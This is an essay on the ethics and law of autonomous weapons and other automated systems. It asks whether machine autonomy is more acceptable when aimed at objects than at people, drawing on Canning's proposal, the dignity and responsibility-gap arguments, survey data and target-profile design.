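# Is AI autonomy more acceptable when it acts on things than when it acts on people?

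## The claim and its different meanings

Weapons and software now carry out many actions that no person approves individually. Many engineers, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers find this acceptable when the machine acts on a thing, such as a missile, a server or a file, but much harder to accept when it acts on a person. Diplomats have spent years arguing over whether to make this view a rule for weapons. Outside the military, people mostly leave it unstated, though a company that lets a program disconnect a computer without approval would probably not let it dismiss an employee the same way.

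### Canning's proposal

In 2006, John Canning put the view very plainly in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a set of briefing slides. Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed two rules for armed robots: "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". He was partly concerned about money. American forces kept a human operator in charge of the trigger on every armed unmanned vehicle to prevent accidental killings. One operator per vehicle is affordable for a handful of vehicles but far too expensive for a large fleet.

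The other part was law. Canning (2009) recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that the centre invited government lawyers to Dahlgren in September 2003 to discuss unmanned systems that would fire without an operator, because the engineers expected legal issues to be a major obstacle.

Canning wanted a machine that would search a battlefield with radar, infrared and low-light cameras, recognise weapons, and destroy or disable them. Before firing, it would warn the enemy soldier that the weapon was a target. Non-lethal devices would then drive the soldier away from it, and guns, missiles or energy beams would destroy the abandoned weapon. If commanders wanted to attack people, such as an enemy's leadership, a human operator would take over by remote control. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the vehicle between the two modes.

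Canning had precedents. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew over the horizon and weaved about, using its own radar to search for a ship. The Captor sea mine detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them, but did not attack surface ships. The Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot air-defence systems all had modes that shot down incoming missiles or aircraft automatically. Canning described each of these as going after the bow or the arrow, never the archer. An enemy could abandon the weapon and live, he argued, or keep using it and die. He added that people might still die "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war". This is a large concession, since a torpedo that sinks a submarine usually kills the crew.

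### The legal background

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict may be fought, contains three relevant rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). The rule of precautions requires attackers to take the feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful, "albeit regrettable" in the ICRC's phrase, if the attacker took those steps and did not expect excessive harm.

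An autonomous weapon makes all three rules harder to apply because the commander does not know exactly which target it will strike or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make in the area and period in which it is active.

None of the three rules makes a target lawful or unlawful just because it is a person or a thing. Canning knew this, and his slides include a remark by an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, that in many situations American forces could target the gun or the individual holding it and "legally there's no difference". Canning's proposal was therefore stricter than the law, because it barred machines, but not human forces, from targeting people who were lawful targets.

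He hoped that targeting things instead of people would make it easier for an autonomous weapon to pass American legal review, which examines whether a weapon can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Recognising a rocket launcher seemed easier than working out whether a man in a crowd was merely angry or a determined enemy. The argument for having an operator authorise every shot would also be weaker if the machine never aimed at people.

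It was unclear whether robots could be built to target weapons rather than people. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) reported the objection that a robot might not reliably tell a weapon from a child's ice cream cone, or hit the weapon without hitting its holder. If so, they wrote, the proposal only postpones the problem of telling targets apart, though it does add a layer of protection. That assessment seems about right.

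### What the words mean

*Autonomy* here means a system's ability, once started, to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route around a flat is autonomous in this sense. Used this way, the word does not imply free will. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish the machine sense, in which a system executes processes without direct oversight, from the philosophical sense, in which an agent makes genuine choices.

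Autonomy also describes specific tasks more than whole machines. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from a Washington think tank, compares a toaster with a mine. Both are simple automatic devices that differ in the task they perform. A self-driving car changes lanes on its own, while a human presumably still picks the destination.

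An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 use nearly the same definition, which includes systems that a human supervises and can stop. Such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches its *target profile*, for example the radar signature or shape of a type of vehicle.

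An action is *object-directed* if its intended target is a thing. For example, a valve that shuts off a pipe when it detects a leak acts on the pipe. An action is *person-directed* if its intended target is a human being, or that person's standing, liberty or account. A gym turnstile that refuses entry to a member the system has barred acts on a person. A *second-order effect* is harm or benefit that reaches people through what happens to the thing. Closing the valve harms the family upstairs by cutting off their water and benefits the neighbours below by keeping their ceiling dry.

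"Directed at" describes a system's aim, which doesn't determine who gets hurt. Phalanx firing at an unmanned missile and Tomahawk homing on a warship are both object-directed, but the warship has a crew. The turnstile is person-directed, but the member loses only an evening's exercise. Lundgren and Wood point out that even a weapon that can only engage equipment may kill if debris from the target falls where people live.

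The doctrine of double effect, a long-standing principle in moral philosophy, addresses this gap between aim and effect. As Lin and colleagues state it, an act with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the good is large enough to compensate, and nobody intends the bad effect. Aim matters a great deal on this view, but it does not settle alone whether an act is permissible, because somebody also has to weigh the harm.

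The distinction is also hard to apply when the thing and the person are close together. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) pointed out that, under Canning's rule, a robot could fire on a soldier's AK-47 without human permission, and the soldier's death would count as collateral damage. The rule permits the shot if it is described as an attack on the rifle, but forbids it if it is described as an attack on the soldier.

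A machine has no private intention that could settle whether it is acting on a thing or a person, so the evidence has to come from what its makers built it to detect and what its users sent it to do. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), for example, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents persons. A profile that matches rifles in people's hands would arguably fall under the ban, whatever the manufacturer called the target.

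### Three claims

The claim that machines may act on things but not on people can have at least three meanings, and evidence against one might not count against the others.

**The intrinsic claim** is that acting on a person without human judgement is wrong in itself, but acting on a thing without it is not. Human Rights Watch (2021) made the first half of this claim, writing that letting machines select and attack humans without meaningful human control "crosses a moral line". The usual argument is that this violates human dignity because a machine cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills. Accident statistics have no bearing on this claim. A critic could refute it by showing that, when a machine and a human soldier make the same mistakes, do the same harm and leave somebody equally answerable, nothing is wrong with the machine's act that is not also wrong with the soldier's. *The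 Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues along these lines, challenging objections that rest on the machine not being human. A critic could also attack the second half by arguing that whatever is wrong with a machine killing a soldier is equally wrong when it kills the same soldier by attacking the tank the soldier is in. This would remove the contrast between people and things without answering the moral objection to machines killing people.

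**The harm claim** is that acting on things causes less expected harm. Expected harm is a sum over possible outcomes, each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability:

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

This is an empirical claim, and people who work on weapons mostly accept something like it. Lundgren and Wood call the use of anti-materiel systems, which attack equipment, "less fraught", partly because platforms carry distinctive markers and may have nobody aboard. Data showing that object-directed systems do as much expected harm as person-directed ones in comparable use could refute the claim. One freak accident would not be enough, but a class of systems with rare, enormous failures might be. The "flash crash" of May 2010, which involved systems that were not aimed at people, suggests what such a class could look like. CNAS recounts that trading algorithms interacting at high speed helped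 to wipe nearly 10% off the US stock market in minutes.

The difficulty is in establishing "comparable use". According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. A good safety record under those conditions might be due more to the absence of civilians and the presence of a supervisor than to the kind of target. Anyone who cites the record to support the harm claim has to separate these causes first.

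**The rule claim** is that a rule drawn at this line is workable, meaning that designers can build to it, inspectors can check it, and users cannot escape it by renaming the target. It could be true even if the intrinsic claim is false. A voting age of eighteen works well enough, although a person's judgement does not suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday. A large number of cases that fall on both sides of the line, like the rifle, would refute the rule claim, and so would systems that change sides too easily. Canning's dial illustrates the second problem because it makes the limit on targets a setting, and an inspector who looks at the vehicle from outside would not see which setting its owner will choose in a war.

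The rule claim is also politically contested. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons triggered by persons and restricts all others to military objectives by nature, meaning objects such as tanks and warships that are military in themselves. The draft before states in August 2026 contained neither provision. In November, a UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of US and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). This is weak evidence against the rule claim, because states disagreed about whether to negotiate binding rules at all, and powerful states may be able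 to follow a rule that they reject.

Canning relied on the second and third claims. He wanted fewer accidental killings and a limit that lawyers could approve, and he doesn't argue in his slides that a machine wrongs a person merely by aiming at one. Campaigners for a ban often start from that intrinsic claim, so the two camps can endorse the same sentence but disagree about what should happen once the machines improve.

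### Four test cases

A radar-hunting munition circles over an area until it picks up the signal of an enemy air-defence radar, then dives on the source. Its target is the transmitter, but the strike can also harm the soldiers who operate the radar and anyone who lives or works nearby.

A security program on a hospital network detects a computer that behaves as if it were infected and disconnects it. The program acts on the computer, but the disconnection can also affect the nurse who was reading a chart on it and the patient whose chart it was.

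A trading algorithm buys and sells shares thousands of times a day in response to changes in their price. Its direct target is a price or an order on an exchange, which is far removed from any human body. But its trades can affect other traders, the company that issued the shares and the savers whose pension fund holds them.

A filter on a social network removes new posts that match patterns of forbidden material. The filter acts on the post, but removing it also affects its author, the people who would have read it and sometimes a person it would have harmed. If the filter also suspends the author's account, the action becomes person-directed under the definition above, though adding this step may change only a single line of code.

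## Moral reasons for treating people differently as targets

An argument for the intrinsic claim must apply even to a machine that makes no mistakes, but must not apply when the target is a thing. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main candidates, nearly all of them about weapons. They have argued at length about whether machines should be allowed to kill people, but less about whether their arguments still apply when the machine targets a tank.

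### Intended and foreseen harm

It isn't obvious why an attacker's aim should matter if the same number of people die either way. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, compares two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians who live nearby. Tim intends the deaths, while Tom only foresees them. If the civilians happened to be away that day, Tom's plan would still work, but Tim's would fail because it depends on killing them.

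The doctrine of double effect treats Tim's act as worse. On the Kantian reading that Leveringhaus describes, this is because Tim uses people's deaths to achieve his end, and so treats those people merely as a means. A person's aim also affects what he does next. If the civilians move to a shelter, Tim has a reason to bomb the shelter, while Tom can be glad they have gone. Weapons differ in a roughly similar way. A weapon that homes in on human bodies will follow people who run away, but one that homes in on a radar signal will stay with the radar, so the operators can save themselves by leaving it. Canning made a similar point when he said that an enemy could abandon the weapon and live.

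Foreseen harm must still be proportionate, and Michael Walzer adds in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that attackers must take due care to limit it. Leveringhaus also worries about harm that nobody intended or foresaw, such as an autonomous submarine sinking a boat full of refugees because it mistook the boat for an enemy vessel. Whoever launched an unpredictable weapon into busy waters may have been reckless, and intending to hit only submarines does not excuse them.

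Three attacks on a tank show the doctrine's uses and limits. In the first, an autonomous missile destroys an empty tank in a depot. Nobody dies, so there is no death to intend or foresee. In the second, the attacker intends to kill the tank's crew of four because the enemy has plenty of tanks but few trained crews. In the third, the attacker only wants a crewed tank off a bridge and would be just as satisfied if the crew climbed out first, so their deaths look like a foreseen side effect.

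That verdict on the bridge is less certain than it seems. Anti-tank warheads often stop a tank by piercing its armour and killing or wounding the crew, so the deaths can be part of how the attack works even if nobody wants them for their own sake. A weapon that wrecked the tracks and left the crew alive would be a much clearer case.

The doctrine mainly protects civilians. On the standard view, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers on purpose, so in the ordinary ethics of war it makes little difference whether an attacker intends the crew's deaths. Intention matters here only if there is some special wrong in a machine doing the killing and that wrong depends on intention.

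### Dignity

The best-known account of that special wrong is based on human dignity. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns warned the UN that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if they could obey the law, partly because robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. When he presented the report, he said "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

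The philosopher Peter Asaro had set out the reasoning in 2012. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is justifiable only if the killing is not arbitrary.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless it rests on a considered and informed decision by someone who appreciates the value of a life and what its loss means.
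3. Only human beings can appreciate these things.
4. Therefore, if a machine decides to kill and no human judgement is involved, the killing is unjustifiable.

Human Rights Watch supports the third premise by pointing out that machines are not living beings, and so cannot understand what they take away.

Asaro's version of the argument is about the duties of whoever does the killing, and Heyns later developed one about the rights of the victim. He argued that everyone has a right to be treated as a complete and unique human being, above all when their life is at stake. A machine applies rules that programmers wrote in advance for hypothetical cases, or that it worked out from past ones. The person it targets has nobody to appeal to and no hope of changing the outcome.

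Neither Asaro's nor Heyns's version of the dignity argument applies to an empty tank, because there is no killing to justify and nobody who might have pleaded for their life. Both apply to a tank with a crew, whatever the attacker's aim. Asaro's premises cover any killing that a machine decides on. Heyns's version applies because a gunner can't appeal to the humanity of a missile, even if its makers cared only about the tank. The dignity argument therefore distinguishes occupied targets from unoccupied ones.

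A common objection is that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either. Leveringhaus develops this objection by separating two choices. A programmer who sends out a machine to kill enemy soldiers has made the larger choice, that enemy soldiers in the area will die. The machine chooses only which of them to hit. When a mortar crew fires at enemy positions, nobody makes that smaller choice, and who dies depends on where the soldiers happen to be. If the mortar doesn't violate the dead soldiers' dignity, it is hard to see why the machine does.

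Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the mortar crew at least know what death is and are risking their own lives. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on assigned coordinates, and returned to base. They never saw the people they killed and probably weren't thinking much about the value of those people's lives. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which points towards pacifism, or none of them do.

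This objection is strong, though perhaps not quite as strong as he thinks. Someone who fires a mortar has at least some idea of what is in the target area at that moment, while someone who releases a weapon that will search for targets for several hours has much less. But this difference is about time and foresight, and it would also apply to a weapon that searched for trucks.

Leveringhaus does think that something is lost when no human is present at the moment of attack. Soldiers have often held their fire out of pity or mercy, even under orders to shoot, while a machine that has selected its target will carry out its program. Even the pilot over Kosovo had to decide to press the button. Leveringhaus admits that this argument is weaker than a claim about dignity. An enemy soldier has no right to mercy, so the loss might be worth accepting if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. The argument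 doesn't apply to destroying an empty tank, since there is nobody to spare.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises two other difficulties. The first is that the modern moral idea of dignity is young and malleable. It is missing from the US Declaration of Independence and was uncommon in English until well into the twentieth century. That seems a poor reason to reject it, since a recent idea can still be right. His second point is better. Armies will probably prefer aircraft that can switch between remote control and autonomy. An outside observer who sees one kill somebody won't know which mode it was in, and so can't tell whether the killing violated the person's dignity. Baker grants that an unseen wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom whom nobody catches. But it is awkward to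 base a law on a wrong that observers can't detect, and this matters more for the rule claim than for the intrinsic one.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to explain what is wrong with killer robots without relying on the word "dignity". He starts from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked how it could be possible to respect people while trying to kill them. Nagel's answer was that hostile acts have to be aimed at the enemy as a person, in a way that takes account of who they are and what they are doing. The rule against attacking civilians reflects this, because it requires an attacker to consider whether a particular person has done anything to make themselves a target. Sparrow's argument can be put like this:

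1. Whatever we do to another person intentionally, even in war, must treat them as a person.
2. Killing an enemy meets this standard only if there is a relationship between killer and killed, in which the killer acknowledges the enemy's humanity.
3. When an autonomous weapon decides whom to attack, nobody stands in that relationship to the victim.
4. Therefore the killing fails to respect the victim's humanity.

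Sparrow himself recognises a weakness in the third premise, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, then the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relationship holds between that officer and the people who die. It doesn't seem to matter that the officer can't tell who they will be. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away doesn't know either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow adds that the machines become harder to regard as mere tools the more advocates of these weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons now in development probably have no agency.

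He therefore relies on convention. Societies differ on what counts as an insult to the dead, and a corpse feels no pain, but mutilating one is still wrong because it expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill people currently expresses a similar contempt, as if they were vermin, because most people understand it that way. He concedes that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics would like. Conventions change, and this one might fade once the weapons became familiar. He still thinks the case is strong enough to justify a treaty, and points out that people once considered chemical weapons a legitimate means of war.

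The word "intentionally" in the first premise makes this argument depend more on what the attacker aims at than the dignity argument does. With an empty tank there is nobody to respect. With the tank on the bridge, an attacker could say that they did nothing intentionally to the crew, and so owed them only the care that anyone owes to bystanders. This excuse is not very convincing when the warhead works by killing the crew, and Sparrow doesn't make it. He thinks machines may become reliable at recognising tanks, ships and aircraft, which usually have people aboard, and he presents the respect argument as an objection that remains even then. If he is right, the respect argument also separates occupied targets from unoccupied ones. If the excuse is sound, the argument separates people from things in something closer to the way the intrinsic claim requires.

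### What the public thinks

If convention settles what respect requires, public opinion is evidence about the ethics. Sparrow relied on a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger and more detailed survey. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

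Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

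In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89, so the typical response is hard to describe as revulsion.

The survey also asked about principles, such as whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. Jungherr and colleagues checked whether people who objected on principle also disliked the six uses. On a common scale where zero means no association, the association between principled objection and support for all six uses together was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was −0.17 for the fully autonomous lethal system alone and slightly positive, at 0.04, for the three non-lethal uses. Opposition to lethal autonomy therefore barely extends to other military uses of AI.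 A belief that AI benefits society predicted support far better, at 0.63 for the six uses together and 0.74 for the autonomous lethal system.

The widely shared sense that autonomous killing is worse than the alternatives is the kind of convention Sparrow needs, but it looks too mild to justify a ban by itself, at least in these nine countries. The wording may have softened the result, because the lethal item describes a defensive system. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to count for more against an offensive one.

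We can learn less from the survey about whether the distinction between people and things matters. Respondents may have pictured "enemy units" as a column of tanks or a platoon of infantry. They objected less to the communications drones, which do act on things, but those drones also kill nobody, so we can't attribute the difference in ratings to the target. To separate the effect of the target from the effect of the deaths, researchers would need to describe the same autonomous weapon causing the same number of deaths, and tell half the respondents that it was aimed at vehicles and the other half that it was aimed at soldiers. If opinion shifted a good deal, the conventional version of the respect argument would give some support to a line between people and things. If it didn't, people would seem to care about the deaths and the lack of human involvement, and not much about what the weapon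 was aimed at.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed a different argument in 2015, which doesn't depend on what anybody happens to find offensive. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets it out before attacking it. In outline:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
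2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Therefore it is wrong to leave such decisions to a machine, even if it kills only the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

To support the first premise, Purves and his colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins an army fighting a just war. Other people's suffering gives him no reason to do or avoid anything. He enjoys following orders, so he obeys the laws of war perfectly and kills scores of enemy soldiers. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending him into battle should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

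Dombrovszki replies that just war theory traditionally requires right intentions of the leaders who take a country to war, not of each soldier. Soldiers act within a chain of command, and it may be enough that their commanders give orders for the right reasons. This seems reasonable. It implies that a sociopath under good command is tolerable, which many people will accept and some won't. Dombrovszki also observes that the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense of their own. The fact that armies want such machines hardly justifies buying them.

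His main objection is that the argument would also condemn driverless cars. A car that can't avoid a crash may have to steer towards one person or another, and it can't do so for moral reasons either. Purves and his colleagues had anticipated this. Their first answer is that people build cars for transport, and the cars make lethal decisions only incidentally. Their second is that cars make such decisions rarely, while autonomous weapons would make them all the time.

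Dombrovszki thinks that the appeal to frequency fails. Enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, he says, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and on that measure the gap between weapons and cars is small. But the sociopath kills only legitimate targets, so if his case is disturbing, the deaths of enemy soldiers have to count. Dombrovszki's stronger objection is that Purves and his colleagues don't say how many lethal decisions are too many for a machine to make. They don't seem very worried about losing this exchange, since they would accept a high standard for any artificial system that makes morally serious decisions, and think it plausible that none could meet it.

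A weapon that targets tanks falls somewhere between the car and the weapon that targets people. Like a carmaker, its makers can say that killing people isn't its purpose. But they can't also say that deaths will be rare, because if the weapon works, it will routinely kill crews. The argument doesn't apply to an empty tank, because no life depends on the decision, but it does apply to the tank on the bridge, where the decision determines whether four people live. It also applies to systems that aren't weapons, such as a program that controls the power supply to an intensive-care ward, which makes life-and-death decisions even though it only operates a switch.

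### The responsibility gap

The last of the four arguments starts from what happens when something goes wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about learning machines in general, whose behaviour their makers can't fully predict. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose that an autonomous weapon destroys a village full of civilians:

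1. Using lethal force in war is permissible only if somebody is answerable for wrongful deaths.
2. The machine isn't answerable, because it doesn't understand what it did and punishing it would be meaningless.
3. The programmers aren't answerable, because they could not predict what the system would learn to do.
4. The commander isn't answerable, because they knew even less about it than the programmers did.
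5. Therefore nobody is answerable, and using the weapon is wrong.

Dombrovszki adds that programmers work in large teams, so it may be impossible to find out who wrote the fatal code, and that a weapon might contain software written for cars.

Amoroso and Tamburrini show how a responsibility gap can arise even if everyone involved has behaved badly. In their example, an autonomous aircraft sorts military buildings from civilian ones. Tests show that it fails to recognise certain civilian buildings 5% of the time. The manufacturer falsifies the figure to 0.5% so that the government will buy it. The defence secretary leaves the failure rate out of the instructions and only advises great caution near civilian buildings. A commander interprets this advice loosely and sends the aircraft over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. None of the three, taken alone, is clearly guilty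 of the war crime of bombing a hospital.

The aircraft in this story was looking for buildings. The reasoning about programmers and commanders doesn't depend on whether the target is a person, so the argument seems to apply to objects too. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it doesn't apply in some cases, such as drones fighting each other with no humans in range, or attacks on military satellites and other uninhabited military infrastructure, because nobody can commit a war crime there. But this is true only if the infrastructure really is military, because the laws of war also protect civilian objects. If an autonomous weapon destroys an empty civilian power station after misidentifying it as military, there may be nobody to blame for that either.

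The gap matters less when the target is a thing. People want someone to answer for a wrongful death, and money is a poor substitute. Money makes up for most of the loss of a transformer, and a state or an insurer can pay without anyone first proving who was at fault. Leveringhaus notes that states already pay for harm they did not order. The United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. If compensation is enough for things, the first premise need only require that someone be liable to pay it, and the argument no longer rules the weapon out. Damage to a power station can still go on to kill people, and then the original premise applies again.

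Leveringhaus also doubts that there is a responsibility gap. People who deploy an autonomous weapon may not know what it will do, but they know it is unpredictable and choose to expose others to the risk. That sounds like an ordinary case of responsibility for recklessness. He is probably right about moral blame. Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because international courts generally need proof of intent or knowledge, and it is disputed whether recklessness is enough. So a commander may deserve blame for a massacre that no court could convict them of. The same problem arises with driverless cars. Dombrovszki points out that scholars mostly try to solve it by arguing over whether the manufacturer or the owner should be responsible. If the law can assign responsibility for cars, it can presumably do something similar for weapons, whatever they are aimed at.

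### The confluence model

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to turn these arguments into a procedure for deciding how much autonomy a weapon may have. They want to combine arguments about duties and rights with arguments about consequences, though the two kinds can conflict. Using a machine that shoots fewer civilians than human soldiers do might be justified by its results and still violate the dignity of everyone it kills. An unarmed machine might make nuclear war more likely without violating anyone's rights.

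Their "confluence model" resolves the conflict by treating the conclusions of duty-based arguments as impossible to override wherever those arguments apply, and by default judging all other cases by their consequences. These must be understood broadly, to include arms races, the temptation to start wars and the stability of nuclear deterrence as well as battlefield casualties. Amoroso and Tamburrini put duties first on legal grounds. They hold that the basic principles of humanitarian, human rights and criminal law belong to a class of norms that no state may set aside for the sake of a greater good. They can therefore rank duties above consequences without settling which moral theory is true.

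They measure human control on a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3 the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level 4 the program will attack unless a person vetoes it, and the person has enough time to do so. At level 5 there is no human involvement in the individual attack. The model gives these results:

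| System | What it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II, a South Korean border gun | People entering the border zone | Level 3: a person approves each attack |
| Brimstone, a British missile that can search for its own targets | Armoured vehicles | Level 4: a person can veto the strike |
| Protective systems mounted on vehicles | Incoming projectiles | At least level 4 where civilians may be close |
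| Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence | Incoming rockets | Level 5 allowed |
| Underwater drones that track nuclear-armed submarines | The submarines' positions | Grounds for a ban at any level |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow full autonomy for Iron Dome, for example. The system detects a rocket, calculates where it will land, and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens an area that its operators have told it to protect. The operators can overrule it in theory, but they have only a fraction of a second to do so, which makes it autonomous in practice. The duty-based arguments don't apply because a rocket has nobody inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini then consider consequences, and expect no destabilising ones from a purely defensive system. They therefore allow autonomy, on condition that officers choose the protected areas with the laws of war in mind. If an interceptor hits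 people, the officer who deployed the system, its programmers and its manufacturer can all be responsible for whatever they did wrong.

In its autonomous mode, Brimstone looks for armoured vehicles, so it is object-directed. The model still requires a person to judge the targets, the area and the time in advance, and to be able to call off the strike if the situation changes. The duty-based arguments apply because vehicles have crews and may have civilians near them. The underwater drones harm nobody directly, but they could expose the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so might make a first strike more tempting. In both cases the model restricts a machine that acts on things, whereas the Red Cross proposal for a ban depends on whether people are the targets that trigger the weapon.

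The model would forbid an autonomous border gun even if it made fewer mistakes than human sentries, because consequences don't count once the duty-based arguments apply. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this result, but anyone persuaded by the comparison with the mortar shell will find it hard to justify. The permission for Iron Dome is less controversial, but it depends on more than the absence of people in the rocket. Amoroso and Tamburrini can say that somebody will be responsible for a stray interceptor because the system does a narrow job in an area that officers have chosen. An interceptor that learned from experience and behaved in ways nobody expected could reopen the responsibility gap, even if it only ever aimed at rockets.

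They also mention a slippery slope, in which a commander who has an autonomous weapon meant only for things might feel compelled by military necessity to use it against people. Brimstone's operators already face a related choice, because the missile has a second mode in which a person picks out each target with a laser. The operators choose between modes partly based on whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

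## Why things are often easier to identify, and what mistakes cost

The moral arguments would apply even if machines never made mistakes. But machines do make them, and many people who are not persuaded by arguments about dignity still prefer an autonomous weapon that targets tanks to one that targets soldiers, because they expect it to be wrong less often. Their case rests partly on how these weapons recognise targets, which is very different from how people do.

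### From a sensor reading to an attack

Someone who fires an artillery shell chooses a place and a time. The shell needs no description of its target, because the gunner has already judged that the target is at that spot. A sailor who lays a naval mine decides only what sort of thing should set it off, and it explodes whenever such a thing arrives. Richard Moyes draws this contrast, between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what", in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons. Autonomous weapons work like the mine, in roughly five steps:

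1. Designers pick features of the intended target that a sensor can measure. Many landmines use weight, certain torpedoes use sound, and some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source.
2. They turn these features into a set of conditions, which is the target profile.
3. A commander decides where and for how long the weapon will be active, and switches it on.
4. The sensor takes readings, and a computer or a simple mechanism compares them with the profile.
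5. If the readings match, the weapon strikes their source. Nobody looks at the readings first.

The comparison can be very crude. In a typical anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate and the profile is any weight above 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms. A profile is always "only an approximation of intent", as Article 36 puts it. Whoever lays an anti-personnel mine wants to hit enemy soldiers, but a child, a goat or a tractor will also set it off.

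Better sensors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy armour with a weapon that homes in on engine heat, which buses also give off. Suppose too that the area contains ten armoured vehicles and thirty civilian ones. If the weapon strikes one of them at random, it has a one in four chance of hitting armour, even though its sensor is working perfectly. In a desert without civilian traffic, the same weapon would hit armour nearly every time. A figure for a weapon's accuracy therefore means little unless we know where it was measured.

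Designers can narrow the profile, for instance to the sound of one particular enemy ship. This reduces false positives, in which the system treats something as a target when it isn't one, but makes the weapon more likely to miss real targets whose signals don't quite fit. Machine learning may produce a better profile than an engineer could write, but it can be hard to find out which features the software relies on. It may confuse a tank with things that look nothing like one to a person, and testing it only on tanks won't reveal these errors.

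According to the ICRC, the profile must describe something that is lawful to attack, the sensor must read it accurately, the software or fuse must respond correctly, and the munition must hit. If each of these went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 81% of attacks would go as intended. Enemies also try to jam, hack and deceive these systems, which makes the systems less reliable in war than in peacetime.

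### How long a target stays lawful

The ICRC argues that commanders should use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between when they switch the weapon on and when it strikes. A warship will still be a warship hours later, but a soldier may surrender or lose consciousness at any moment, and it is then illegal to attack him because he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Civilians can change status too, since they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop.

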